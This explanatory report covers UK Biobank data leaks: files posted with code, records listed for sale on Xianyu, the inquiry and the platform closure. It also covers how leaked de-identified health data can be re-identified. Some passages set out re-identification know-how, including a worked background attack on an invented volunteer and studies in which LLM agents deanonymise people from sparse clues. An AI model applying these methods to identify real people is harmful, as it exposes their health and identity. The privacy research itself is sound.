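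Rimesh Patel, a security specialist, suggested a compromise in 2025. Researchers everywhere could still apply, but access to the most valuable data, such as whole genomes, would require an extra check on national interests. This would let a Chinese team study diet and heart disease without giving it every volunteer's genome. It would also slow genetic research, in which Chinese teams are among UK Biobank's more productive users. And it would work only if the government were willing to say which applicants worried it.

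## Do vetting and contracts prevent misuse?

The case for trusting researchers with UK Biobank's data depends on approved users mostly following the rules and on the Material Transfer Agreement (MTA) deterring most of the others. On the available evidence, few approved researchers have deliberately misused the data. Volunteers' records have still appeared on public websites many times, usually because an honest researcher made a mistake. In at least two cases in April 2026, the person responsible was someone UK Biobank had never vetted, who used a colleague's account.

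### Records published with computer code

Many scientists publish the code behind a paper on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. Suppose Elena Marsh, the fictional epidemiologist, keeps her code in the same folder as a downloaded table of volunteers' records. If she uploads the whole folder, anyone can read the table. Even if she deletes it the next day, a visitor could still find it, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of a project's files.

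Researchers have often made UK Biobank data public by mistake. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Science Media Centre in June 2026 that the data had leaked publicly "hundreds of times in the past year". Rocher is a critic of UK Biobank, but UK Biobank itself acknowledged to participants in March 2026, after a report in The Guardian, that some researchers had unintentionally posted de-identified data along with their code.

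UK Biobank's inquiry named GitHub as by far the largest of the sites involved, but gave no total for leaks or takedown requests. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* explains that some researchers remove the files voluntarily, and that UK Biobank otherwise uses legal means such as a notice under American copyright law. A count of notices would therefore miss leaks that researchers removed voluntarily. About a quarter of the files named in the notices contain genetic data, and many of the rest are tables.

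If "hundreds" means at least 200, there was about one leak for every seven or eight of the 1,500 institutions that UK Biobank had allowed to download data. Some institutions may have leaked more than once, and some files may have been online for years before anyone noticed. Even so, the number of leaks is hard to reconcile with Collins's earlier claim that misuse was negligible, unless he meant only deliberate misuse.

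Stricter vetting would not have helped much, because no background check can predict whether Marsh will look through a folder before uploading it. Training might help, but Rocher's count covers a period after UK Biobank made training compulsory.

UK Biobank now scans code-sharing sites every day. One program searches every version of every file for patterns such as volunteers' codes. An AI system then assesses what the project is for and whether it exposes real records. People check the results before UK Biobank acts on them.

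The scans should shorten how long a file stays public, but they can't undo the exposure. Anyone could have copied the file in the meantime, and the inquiry conceded that UK Biobank might not know who had. It also found the problem on Software Heritage, an archive that preserves public code, where a table could survive after its owner deleted it from GitHub.

In the summer of 2026 Collins warned researchers that posting participant data with code was a material breach of the contract, and that UK Biobank would punish it. The threat gives researchers a reason to be careful, but it might also discourage them from reporting their own mistakes.

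### The listings of April 2026

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling volunteers' records on Xianyu. Xianyu, owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, is a marketplace where members of the public sell to each other. Staff searched the site and found more than 160 listings, from about 100 sellers, that mentioned UK Biobank or seemed to offer its data.

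Most of the listings were harmless, offering either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download free. Some also mentioned other large health studies, including the China Kadoorie Biobank and All of Us. Three listings appeared to offer real participant-level data. Murray told MPs in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* (2026) that at least one seemed to cover all 500,000 volunteers.

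UK Biobank's staff contacted the first seller, posing as interested buyers. The seller sent screenshots of some of the records, which included coded diagnoses. UK Biobank's analysts used project-specific codes in the screenshots to trace the records to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The scientist in charge there said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and put them up for sale.

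The third listing gave too little detail to identify the data. A company that UK Biobank pays to monitor the internet and dark web obtained an extract, which contained a limited set of health outcomes. The codes matched a project at Tongji Hospital. The project's lead scientist blamed a temporary employee, also unregistered, who had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

In the second listing, the seller advertised code for extracting protein measurements and showed a screenshot of a table. UK Biobank traced the codes in the table to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead scientist in Beijing obtained the seller's dataset and reported that it was not the one UK Biobank had supplied to the project. UK Biobank checked and agreed. The dataset belonged to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital,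 which had three partner institutions of its own. Nobody has yet explained how one seller came to have a screenshot from the Beijing project and a dataset from the Shanghai one.

A second anonymous tip arrived on 25 April, after the news had broken. It concerned MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis. UK Biobank could not link the sample dataset that came with the tip to a particular project, but it traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to Soochow University. When the inquiry reported in June, UK Biobank was still trying to find out whether MUMDATA had used the records only for teaching.

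### What UK Biobank could not check

The inquiry committee acknowledged that it relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts and had little chance to verify them. It knew only what the hospitals had told it about who the sellers were and what they wanted. A hospital facing a ban has a reason to blame a student or a temporary worker, although these explanations may well be true.

UK Biobank believes that the records in all three cases left through the platform's unchecked exports. That fits the first and third cases, but the evidence is much thinner for the second, where nobody has admitted anything. Even in the first case, the claim depends on what the hospital reported, because the project at Second Xiangya had also downloaded data in earlier years. The source of the records matters because output checks on the platform cannot stop someone from selling an old download.

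It is similarly unclear whether anyone bought the data. Alibaba told the government that it did not believe anyone had bought from the three listings before it removed them. But Xianyu only carries the advertisements, and sellers deliver data by other means, such as an online storage service, so a private sale might have left no trace on Xianyu. The Beijing scientist and UK Biobank's contractor had each obtained real records connected with a listing, so the records were available to people who asked.

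UK Biobank might never have known about the listings without the first email. It already had controls for finding exposed data, and DNAnexus was monitoring the platform, but an independent risk expert who advised the committee found that UK Biobank's controls had not alerted it to any of the listings. By June, DNAnexus had handed over activity logs going back to mid-2024. UK Biobank warned that the logs might be incomplete and that reviewing them would take some time.

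### How the sellers avoided the vetting

In both of the explained cases, UK Biobank had no chance to vet the person who took the data. It had vetted the account owner, and the hospital had signed the contract. The student and the temporary worker had not applied for access and presumably had not done the training.

Louise Thomas, the imaging researcher who has defended wide access, was shocked that the breaches involved legitimate users' logins. "In this day and age, does anyone casually share login details?" she asked. People in busy laboratories probably do. A new student may wait weeks to register, while a colleague at the next desk already has an account. DNAnexus asks for a second proof of identity, which helps against a stranger with a stolen password, but not if the account's owner reads out the code or leaves the computer logged in.

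The contract was more useful after the data had leaked than before. UK Biobank could write to a named scientist at each hospital, demand an explanation and threaten something the hospital valued. It would have had nobody to ask if it had put the same files on a public website. Within weeks, two of the hospitals had told UK Biobank who was responsible.

The contract was weaker as a deterrent, because a ban mostly punishes people other than the one who shared the data. A hospital's epidemiologists may lose years of work because of one student or temporary employee. They now have a strong reason to watch who uses their accounts, so the April bans may prevent more sharing than the contract's wording did.

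Deliberate theft still seems rare. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers when it closed the platform, so three listings is about one for every 9,500 researchers. The true number could be higher, since UK Biobank learned of these three only through a tip, but the great majority of users would be honest even if there were ten times as many.

### Copies that nobody has accounted for

The listings drew attention to the platform, but many more copies of the data are outside it. According to the inquiry, UK Biobank had allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before August 2024, and about 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had not confirmed that they had deleted their data. These groups may overlap with the 200 exempt institutions and with those behind the 1,200 unfinished projects, so adding the figures could count some copies twice. Some institutions might also have downloaded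 records from the platform against the rules, according to the inquiry, which could not say how many.

The 700 are the most worrying group. Their right to use the data has expired, and UK Biobank says it has sent reminders. Some have probably deleted everything and ignored the paperwork, perhaps because the scientist in charge has moved or retired. But even a signed confirmation would not prove that every copy was gone. Marsh's university could honestly report that it had wiped its server while a former student still had the table on an old laptop.

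The inquiry recommended audits, but did not mention any that UK Biobank had already done. An auditor could confirm that a university had a system for tracking copies and had followed it. That would be better than a form, but no auditor can prove that no copy of a file remains anywhere. Rocher called recovering the data "an enormous task", and pointed out that auditing can do nothing about files that have already leaked online.

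The conditions for returning to the platform give UK Biobank a stronger way to press for deletion. One forgotten dataset could hold up every UK Biobank user at a university, so colleagues may press a department to act even if it has ignored emails for two years. This will not work on institutions that do not want to use UK Biobank again.

### How the number of copies affects the risk

The earlier calculation for 4,000 projects also works for institutions. Suppose each institution with a copy has a 0.1% chance (again an invented rate) of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* institutions in a year is then 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>.

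| Institutions with a copy | Chance of a leak within one year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 200 | 18% | 86% |
| 700 | 50% | over 99% |
| 1,500 | 78% | over 99% |

A leak in any given year would be unlikely with 20 institutions but likely with 1,500, even if each institution were just as careful. The 200 institutions with exemptions would be enough to make a leak likely within ten years.

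Better vetting could lower the rate, but to bring the yearly risk for 1,500 institutions down to 2%, it would have to make each one about 75 times less likely to leak data, with a yearly chance of one in 74,000. It is hard to imagine a background check that could achieve this, or any way to tell whether it had. UK Biobank can reduce the number of copies far more easily.

In practice, the risks are correlated. Many researchers might copy the same code template that uploads the data folder by default, or several might hear that sellers on Xianyu are making money. Leaks would then cluster, so the same average rate would produce more years with no leaks and more leaks in the years that had any.

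A rate of 0.1% is also much too low for careless exposure. Rocher's count suggests a rate at least a hundred times higher, if most of the leaks came from different institutions. The 0.1% figure may be about right or too high for deliberate sale. The calculation also counts all leaks equally, even though one might expose 50 people's blood pressure and another might expose half a million people's diagnoses.

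Moving everyone to the platform reduces the number of copies of the data but leaves tens of thousands of accounts, and with that many, somebody will share a password. UK Biobank can't prevent every such lapse, so it has to limit how much data one misused account can release. This is a better reason for output checks than any doubt about researchers' honesty.

### The inquiry and its nine recommendations

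UK Biobank's board set up the Oversight Committee on 24 April, received its report on 1 June and published it three days later. The nine recommendations were to

1. tell a standing committee of the board about serious incidents within 24 hours;
2. keep contact details for all participants and be able to write to them on the same day;
3. commission an outside review of UK Biobank's defences against hacking;
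4. review the whole process for granting access, including monitoring and tougher sanctions;
5. create a security team to look for misuse and exposed data;
6. remove downloaded copies from researchers' computers and audit the deletions;
7. stop downloads of participant-level data from the platform, using output checks;
8. commission research, with other data holders, on the risk of re-identification;
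9. review how much risk the board is willing to accept.

The fourth to seventh would do most to prevent misuse. The first two came from mistakes in UK Biobank's response. The full board did not hear about the listings until 21 April, a week after the tip. Participants heard later still, many of them from the news. UK Biobank emailed about 313,000 people between 28 April and 1 May, in batches so that spam filters would not block the messages, and then posted letters to another 112,000. The committee found that the delay upset participants more than anything else. By 22 May, 158 participants, about 0.04% of those UK Biobank could contact, had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

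The committee was hardly independent of the organisation it was investigating. Three of its five members were trustees. Bernard Taylor, who led it, also chairs the committees responsible for UK Biobank's risks and for its handling of information. Michael Ferguson chairs the committee that approves applications. Nicola Perrin chairs the ethics committee and had publicly defended Chinese researchers' access in 2025. The other two members, Anthony Finkelstein and Adrian Smith, were not trustees but already sat on the information committee under Taylor.

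Its secretary, Jonathan Sellors, was UK Biobank's general counsel and data protection officer. He had helped manage the response in April and was one of the seven executives Taylor and Ferguson interviewed, all on one day. They also spoke to two participants, both chosen by UK Biobank's head of participant engagement.

UK Biobank's website lists an "independent cyber security expert" as a sixth member of the committee. The inquiry report does not name this person and describes them only as an adviser. The expert attended the interviews and wrote a separate commentary, which contains some of the most useful criticism, including that the monitoring failed.

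Ewan Birney, who runs the European Bioinformatics Institute, told the Science Media Centre that the report was independent and thorough. "Independent" is generous, since insiders ran the inquiry. But if it had been designed to protect UK Biobank, the report would probably have left out the 700 institutions with unconfirmed deletions and the fact that only an anonymous email had revealed the listings. The insiders also knew where to look, and finished in under six weeks.

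They examined earlier decisions less closely. Taylor apologised that UK Biobank "had not moved quickly enough" to police researchers' use of the data. The committee described how the platform came to allow unchecked exports, but did not say who had accepted that risk or whether they should have, even though the loss of participants' data already topped UK Biobank's list of strategic risks. An outside panel might have questioned this more closely. The same committee is now overseeing the work it recommended, and Taylor's risk committee is to carry out the ninth recommendation.

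### Bans and official enquiries

UK Biobank banned four hospitals: Second Xiangya, Tongji, Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union. It is closing every project at Second Xiangya and Tongji, and may reconsider the other two bans after investigating the second listing. The inquiry recorded that UK Biobank had written to the Shanghai hospital whose project matched the dataset, but did not mention a ban.

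A ban's effect also depends on how much of an institution it covers. Second Xiangya is part of Central South University, which has its own approved projects. UK Biobank did not ban the university but asked it for assurances about the hospital. This spares researchers who had nothing to do with the sale, but it relies on the hospital and the rest of the university not sharing data.

Other sanctions are hard for outsiders to see. Murray had told MPs that UK Biobank once suspended Yale University for misuse. medConfidential's *Biobank's (April) Breach in Context* objects that the public list of projects shows none that was obviously closed for breaking the rules, and concludes that any penalty must have been minor. That goes beyond the evidence, since a serious suspension could have been lifted later. But a penalty that other universities never hear about will not deter them. UK Biobank could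 publish a short list of breaches and penalties each year without naming individuals.

Thomas wanted to know what legal action would follow, and suggested that the institutions responsible should perhaps pay for the new output checks. The committee left tougher sanctions to the wider review of access.

UK Biobank reported itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, on 17 April and had answered the regulator's questions by 5 May. On 29 April the regulator's criminal investigators opened a separate enquiry into whether a third party had broken the Data Protection Act. UK Biobank is not the suspect, and its lawyers were assisting the enquiry in June. British investigators may find it difficult to reach a seller in China, even if they can identify one.

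UK Biobank also informed the Charity Commission, the Human Tissue Authority and the research ethics committee that approves its work. The Health Research Authority appoints that committee, and its chief executive, Matt Westmore, said in June that it was investigating under its standard procedures. These bodies can demand information that UK Biobank's own committee could not or did not obtain, but none of them can retrieve the copies.

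### The closure and its cost

UK Biobank began shutting down the platform at 10:45 am on 23 April, shortly before Murray spoke in the Commons. The government had asked it to stop access until it could prevent further downloads of this kind. The shutdown interrupted running analyses, and researchers received an explanation by email at 12:15 pm.

Researchers wrote to UK Biobank about the thesis deadlines, conference papers and grant milestones they would miss. Most said they understood the decision, but many were frustrated that nobody could tell them when the closure would end. By June, Thomas said, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers were stuck and "work has ground to a halt". UK Biobank did not charge for data storage during the closure and covered the cost of the interrupted analyses.

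In the short term, the closure favoured teams that still worked on downloaded data, a practice UK Biobank wanted to end. Teams that had followed the newer rules and moved all their work to the platform lost access at once. Those with an old download and a valid contract could presumably carry on, although their copies were harder to protect.

New users have had to wait too, because UK Biobank stopped taking applications and aimed to accept them again in late 2026. If Marsh had a new idea about noise and dementia in May, she could do little more than prepare the application form. UK Biobank also paused additions to the collection, and *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) puts the next release in the first half of 2027.

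In *Ongoing closure of the UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank staff acknowledged the "serious consequences for researchers" and said they were working towards reopening it. The reopening was due to begin in September. On 14 September, a researcher was still asking below Collins's announcement whether researchers could at least continue analysing data without exporting results.

UK Biobank had meanwhile hired outside security specialists. In its contract notice of 9 July, *Security Review following a data incident* (2026), it asked for prioritised recommendations and a summary suitable for outside readers. The specialists' review was probably the basis for the security clearance that Collins announced in October. If UK Biobank published the summary, outsiders could see what the specialists had tested, and whether they had looked at shared accounts as well as hacking.

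The platform still needed official approval, and Collins said UK Biobank would contact project leaders once it was approved. Caixin reported on 13 November that UK Biobank would then examine researchers' and institutions' identities, qualifications and ability to manage data, and would look for breaches more actively. Closer identity checks would address the weakness that the two unregistered sellers had used, provided the checks continued after the first login.

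The University of Manchester's invitation to its December meeting is the latest sign of progress and describes the dataset as "reopening". Neither the invitation nor Collins's October announcement confirms that any researcher is back at work, so access had probably not resumed on a large scale by early December 2026.

The first researchers to return will be unable to export results until manual checks begin. Collins had planned to start the checks in late 2026, which now looks doubtful. UK Biobank had earlier hoped to have even the automated system around the end of 2026. The closure has lasted more than seven months, longer than the six-month extension UK Biobank gave every project.

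## How much harm can leaked de-identified data do?

UK Biobank's main reassurance to volunteers is that nobody seems to have been hurt. Collins told them in March 2026 that after 14 years UK Biobank had "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". The inquiry repeated the claim in June and put the rate of unwilling identification at less than one in 500,000. If that is right, leaking de-identified records breaks a promise but does little harm to the people in them.

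### Why the absence of known cases proves little

UK Biobank can't see what people do with copies of its data outside its platform, and it learned of the April 2026 listings only through a tip. Someone who finds a former wife's record in a leaked file has no reason to tell UK Biobank. A blackmailer would have to tell the victim, but the victim might assume the information came from a hospital or a relative.

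Suppose UK Biobank had a 5% chance of hearing about any given re-identification. If there had been ten, the chance that it heard about none would be 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. If there had been 50, the chance would be about 8%. The lack of known cases is therefore fair evidence against large-scale re-identification, but very weak evidence against a handful of cases. The figure "less than one in 500,000" means only that UK Biobank has not heard of any cases, and is not a measured rate.

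Elsewhere the inquiry was more careful, accepting that a "motivated actor" could identify a volunteer by combining the records with public information, though not easily. It also criticised research on the subject for lacking "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour". Lord Tarassenko, a volunteer who has also led a study using the data, told the House of Lords that the risk was "not zero, but it is a very low probability", according to Parallel Parliament.

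### How a few facts can lead to one record

*An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026) distinguishes isolating a record from identifying the person it describes. A record may be the only one with a certain combination of details without anyone knowing whose it is. But an attacker who already knows the person can use those details to find the record and will then know whose it is. Specialists call this a background attack.

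Suppose a neighbour of Margaret Hill, the invented volunteer, knows she took part and gets hold of a leaked file. Volunteers were 40 to 69 when they joined, which gives about 360 possible birth months, and each attended one of 22 assessment centres. If volunteers were spread evenly, each fact would narrow the search as follows.

| What the neighbour knows about Margaret | Records that still match |
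|---|---|
| Only that she took part | 500,000 |
| Her sex | 250,000 |
| Her year of birth as well | 8,333 |
| Her month of birth as well | 694 |
| Her assessment centre as well | 32 |

The neighbour also remembers that an ambulance took Margaret away with a stroke in March 2015. If 3% of volunteers had a stroke in 15 years of hospital records, the chance that a given volunteer had one in that month is 0.03 ÷ 180, or one in 6,000. There are 31 other people in Margaret's group, so the chance that any of them also had a stroke that month is about one in 200. The neighbour has almost certainly found her record and can read the rest of it.

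This calculation uses an invented stroke rate. It also assumes that sex, birth month, centre and illness are unrelated, that the neighbour's facts are right, and that the hospital recorded the stroke in the same month. Some centres saw more people than others, and strokes are more common among older people, so some volunteers would have more possible matches than Margaret and some fewer. Even in a group ten times as large, the chance of another match would be only about 5%.

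Someone can sometimes identify a participant in de-identified data without knowing any medical fact about them. medConfidential's *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) quotes UK Biobank as saying in April 2026 that the data on offer included month and year of birth and the date of the visit to the assessment centre. If the centres saw 500,000 people over about 1,000 working days, about 500 came each day. Sex and month and year of birth would divide them into 720 possible groups, and about half of the 500 would be alone in their group. An old social media post about the visit might be enough to find such a person in the data.

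These figures are hard to reconcile with the inquiry chair's letter to participants, which said that the data contained no direct identifiers "nor any indirectly identifiable information". UK Biobank does remove some indirect identifiers, but a month of birth also becomes one when somebody combines it with other facts.

The neighbour's task is harder if she doesn't know whether Margaret took part, because the matching record could belong to a stranger. About 5.5% of the people UK Biobank invited over the whole of recruitment joined, below the early figure of 9%, so before the neighbour looks, there is a 5.5% chance that Margaret is in the file. The chance that a stranger's record matches is about 0.5%, so a single match would still be Margaret's about 92% of the time. If the neighbour knew only the year of the stroke, or the file gave only the year, far more strangers would match, and a single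 match would be Margaret's only about half the time. Replacing dates with years therefore gives volunteers some protection, but it would ruin a study that needs to know which of two illnesses came first.

### The Guardian's test with a real volunteer

In March 2026, the Guardian tested whether a volunteer could be identified in leaked UK Biobank data. Researchers had accidentally published a file of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants. The volunteer gave a reporter her month and year of birth and details of a major operation, and the reporter used them to find her diagnoses, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. If birth months were evenly spread, about 1,100 people in a file that size would share her month and year of birth, so the details of the operation narrowed the search more than her birth date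 did.

Collins replied that this was "not a failure of our approach to data confidentiality", because the volunteer had supplied the information herself. He said an outsider would need specific, matching information that they knew to be hers. Rocher and Morley answered in an April 2026 BMJ editorial, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, that the reporter had needed "just two easily known facts".

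Rocher and Morley make the stronger argument. The volunteer's consent made the test ethical, but her relatives and colleagues probably know her birthday and about her operation anyway. Still, one successful test on one person doesn't show how often the method would work. It would do much worse on volunteers who have never been in hospital, or whose friends don't know why they went.

### How often people are unique

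Most datasets cover only part of a population, and some statisticians argue that this protects people, because nobody can be sure that a match is the right person. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) tested that argument in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*. They used five collections of records, including American census data and a leaked Turkish population register, to make 210 test populations with different sets of attributes. Their statistical model learned from a sample how common each combination of attributes was, then estimated the chance that a particular person's combination was unique in the whole population.

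If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of having a certain combination of characteristics, the chance that a person who has it is the only one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. The chance that an attacker matches that person correctly is higher, at (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>) ÷ (*np*), because an attacker guessing between two people, for example, will be right half the time.

Rocher and colleagues applied this to a case from the 1990s, when Latanya Sweeney identified the hospital records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, using his postcode, date of birth and sex. They estimated a 58% chance that Weld was unique on those three facts and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right man. If the records had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

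The model still performed well when fitted to only 1% of a population. Of the people it calculated were more than 95% likely to be unique, about one in 15 were not unique. This seriously weakens the argument that incomplete data protect people.

The best-known result, from Rocher and colleagues, is that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans. The underlying estimate is for Massachusetts and assumes that the attacker has all 15 correct. It measures how distinctive people are rather than how many will ever be identified. The study did not use UK Biobank data, but UK Biobank has far more than 15 facts about each volunteer.

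*Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) points out that a larger sample may contain more people who resemble each other, but does little to protect someone who is unusual in the population as a whole. A volunteer with a rare brain tumour would stand out even in a dataset as large as UK Biobank's.

### Tracing people through their relatives' DNA

UK Biobank regards the risk from genetic data as small because an attacker would need another copy of the volunteer's DNA with a name attached. But a relative's DNA may be enough. Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018), in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, studied 1.28 million people who had bought consumer DNA tests. They projected that about 60% of searches for someone of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative.

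An investigator who finds such a relative can draw up a family tree and look for a descendant of the right age and sex from the right area. UK Biobank's records supply the age and sex, and sometimes an area. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets*, a review, describes how the 2018 team tried this on an anonymous woman in a research study. They searched for her relatives by DNA in GEDmatch, a public genealogy database, and worked out her surname from the matches. The review also cites an estimate that a database covering 2% of a population would contain a third cousin of nearly everyone in that population.

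None of this work used UK Biobank data, and the success rate in Britain would depend on how many volunteers' relatives have put their DNA online. The method takes time and some skill in genealogy. But it undermines UK Biobank's reasoning, because a volunteer who avoids DNA websites can't stop a third cousin from joining one. Whole genomes stayed on the platform, but for years researchers could download less complete genetic data.

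Other ways of identifying people from DNA work badly. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* tested whether an attacker could match genomes to photographs by predicting features such as eye colour from the photographs. Few of the top matches were correct, even when the researchers used people's true features instead of the predicted ones.

### What AI changes

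AI agents can now do much of the searching that used to need an expert. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a well-known attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. The researchers gave an agent a few of one customer's ratings, with some of the scores and dates altered, and asked it to find that customer among 1,000. With two ratings, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and one running Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older, hand-built method. With eight ratings, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time.

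Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 search histories from a set that the internet company AOL released in 2006. The agent searched the web and correctly named the people behind ten of them, as far as the researchers could confirm. The researchers had chosen histories that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, so the one-in-four rate doesn't apply to ordinary users.

Two other experiments used text that people had written or spoken. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified users of the technology forum Hacker News from their pseudonymous profiles, using AI to do work that would take a human investigator hours. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to specific publications.

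A study of health data had more mixed results. In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) matched recordings of the heart's electrical activity from 109 people and were right 85% of the time. But they wrongly matched 15.6% of people outside the known group to someone in it. At that rate, an attacker searching 500,000 recordings would get about 78,000 false matches.

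Only The Guardian's test used UK Biobank records.

| Work | Data | Main result | UK Biobank data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian's test | Hospital diagnoses of over 400,000 volunteers | Found one willing volunteer | Yes |
| Rocher and colleagues | Censuses and surveys | 15 attributes make 99.98% of people unique | No |
| Erlich and colleagues | DNA of 1.28 million consumers | About 60% of searches find a third cousin or closer | No |
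| Ko and colleagues | Film ratings and web searches | 79% success from two ratings; ten people named from 40 search histories | No |
| Lermen and colleagues | Online profiles and interviews | Identified people with few errors | No |
| Li | 24 interviews with scientists | Linked six to publications | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Heart recordings of 109 people | 85% accuracy, with many false matches | No |

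The AI results don't transfer directly to UK Biobank, because language models are especially good at picking up clues in free text, which UK Biobank withholds. They could still search the web for people who have written about their own operations, perhaps on a fundraising page, and compare the dates with a leaked file. If that takes a person three hours for each name, 1,000 names would take well over a year of full-time work. AI agents working in parallel could do it much faster, so attacks on many volunteers at once have become more plausible.

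UK Biobank's inquiry calls for outside researchers to measure the risk, accounting for the latest AI models, rare diseases and what volunteers post about themselves. One expert commenting for the Science Media Centre urged UK Biobank to repeat this review regularly as models improve. That seems right, because stronger models than the ones in these experiments already exist.

The most useful study would be a motivated intruder test, in which testers try to identify real people in a dataset. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) reports one on search records anonymised to comply with an EU law. Alphabet, Google's parent company, checked the testers' matches against the original accounts. The testers identified some people and concluded that the effort would not deter an attacker. They had targeted people with a lot of public information about them, such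 as lawyers, so the results are weaker evidence about everyone else. UK Biobank could run a similar test with volunteers who agreed to it, and it holds the names needed to check the matches.

### How likely and how serious the harm is

A leak can hurt a volunteer only if somebody gets a copy of the data, wants to identify the volunteer, knows enough about them, and matches them to the right record. Most of the research measures only the last step. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many people with copies would want to identify a volunteer.

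The danger is probably small for most volunteers, though an average over all 500,000 hides the greater danger to some. A stranger gains little from learning that a retired teacher in Stockport takes blood pressure tablets. But if a volunteer's former partner, employer or political opponent gets the file and knows a few dates, the arithmetic suggests that they would often find the volunteer's record.

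The University of Portsmouth's *UK Biobank records listed for sale in China* names fraud, bribery and unwelcome commercial use as people's main fears, and argues that the danger depends on the type of data. De-identified health records are of little use for ordinary fraud because they contain no bank details. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) similarly rates the overall risk from research data as lower than the risk from breaches at insurers and hospitals.

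Blackmail and humiliation are more realistic dangers. According to medConfidential, the data on offer in April covered mental health, lifestyle and medical history, and some people would pay a great deal to keep those private. A leaked file can also expose someone whose record nobody has found. If it came from a study that included only people with dementia, the neighbour would learn Margaret's diagnosis by knowing that she took part.

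These attacks have succeeded on other datasets. Rocher and colleagues report that Australia's health department released de-identified medical records for 10% of the population in 2016, and that researchers re-identified some patients within six weeks. Journalists later found German politicians in a supposedly anonymous set of browsing histories, along with information about their health and sexual preferences. Researchers and journalists publish such results as warnings, so the known cases are better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals have done.

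### The loss of trust

A leak can wrong a volunteer even if nobody identifies her. She agreed to let approved researchers use her records for health research, but somebody advertised them on a shopping site. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argues that the main ethical problem is this unauthorised movement of data, and that institutions must stay accountable for what happens after they grant access.

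Few volunteers withdrew. By 22 May 2026, UK Biobank had tried to contact roughly 425,000 people and had received 276 requests to withdraw. Of the people who made these requests, 158 had confirmed, nine had changed their minds and 109 were undecided. Most of those who confirmed chose to stop all further use of their data. They made up about one in 2,700 of the people UK Biobank had tried to contact. If all the undecided people also withdrew, the total would be 267, or 0.06%.

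For comparison, 31 people withdrew after the reports about insurance companies and 166 after those about researchers in China. The China reports led to about as many withdrawals as the listings had by late May, even though the reports described access that UK Biobank had approved, while the listings involved a real breach. UK Biobank also wrote to every volunteer it could reach about the listings, which would normally prompt more people to act. Volunteers' decisions seem to depend on more than the danger to their own records.

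Withdrawals are a crude measure of trust. Volunteers who are angry with UK Biobank may stay because withdrawing does not delete copies that have already leaked, or because they still want to help find a treatment for dementia. The woman in The Guardian's test said she would stay. Others may remain enrolled but ignore the next questionnaire. UK Biobank received 1,716 calls and emails about the listings by 22 May, more than ten for every confirmed withdrawal, and its inquiry found that volunteers who first heard the news from the media suffered a "trust shock".

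The wider public has been less forgiving of other health data projects. Rocher and Morley write that 1.5 million people opted out of sharing their records beyond their own care before the government scrapped care.data, a planned database of GP records in England, in 2016. During a similar scheme in 2021, opt-outs almost doubled in a month. The opt-out rate in England is now 5.58%. If the same share of the 425,000 left, UK Biobank would lose nearly 24,000 people.

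That comparison is imperfect, because care.data would have included people who never volunteered, while UK Biobank's participants chose to join. But future studies have to recruit from the wider public. Rocher and Morley cite a British online survey, published in 2022, in which people from minority ethnic groups were among the least willing to share health data for research. If leaks put off these groups most, new studies will represent them even less well. The survey predates the listings, so it can't show whether the listings changed anyone's mind. UK Biobank could learn more by asking a random sample of its own volunteers the same questions every year.

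### Why a leak cannot be undone

UK Biobank's inquiry judged that the April incident "has been contained rapidly", noting that the listings had been removed, no sales had been confirmed and the data contained no names. Alibaba could take down the listings, but neither it nor UK Biobank could confirm that every copy of the data was gone.

Margaret could change a stolen password, but she can't change the month of her stroke or her DNA, half of which each of her children shares. A leaked file that nobody can connect to her in 2026 may be easy to connect to her in 2036, because more of her relatives may have joined genealogy sites and attackers will have better AI.

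Some of the danger fades over time. A stolen copy contains no diagnoses made after the theft, and fewer people will care about a 2015 hospital visit. About 57,000 volunteers have died, though their genetic data could still reveal something about their families. UK Biobank can also reduce what a future leak would expose by giving each project fewer fields and less exact dates, but this won't protect data that have already left its systems.

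## Who should be able to study the sensitive parts of AI systems?

A leaked health record can hurt a volunteer only if someone works out whom it describes. A stolen AI model is easier to misuse, because anyone who has the file can run it. The companies with the most capable models therefore limit most outsiders to sending prompts and reading the answers, and very few see anything more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers still decide what access outsiders get, and that access to model internals, source code and training data is "currently highly limited".

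Many safety researchers think they cannot judge a model's safety from its answers alone. They disagree with AI companies, and with each other, about who should see more than the answers and whether those people need a copy of the model.

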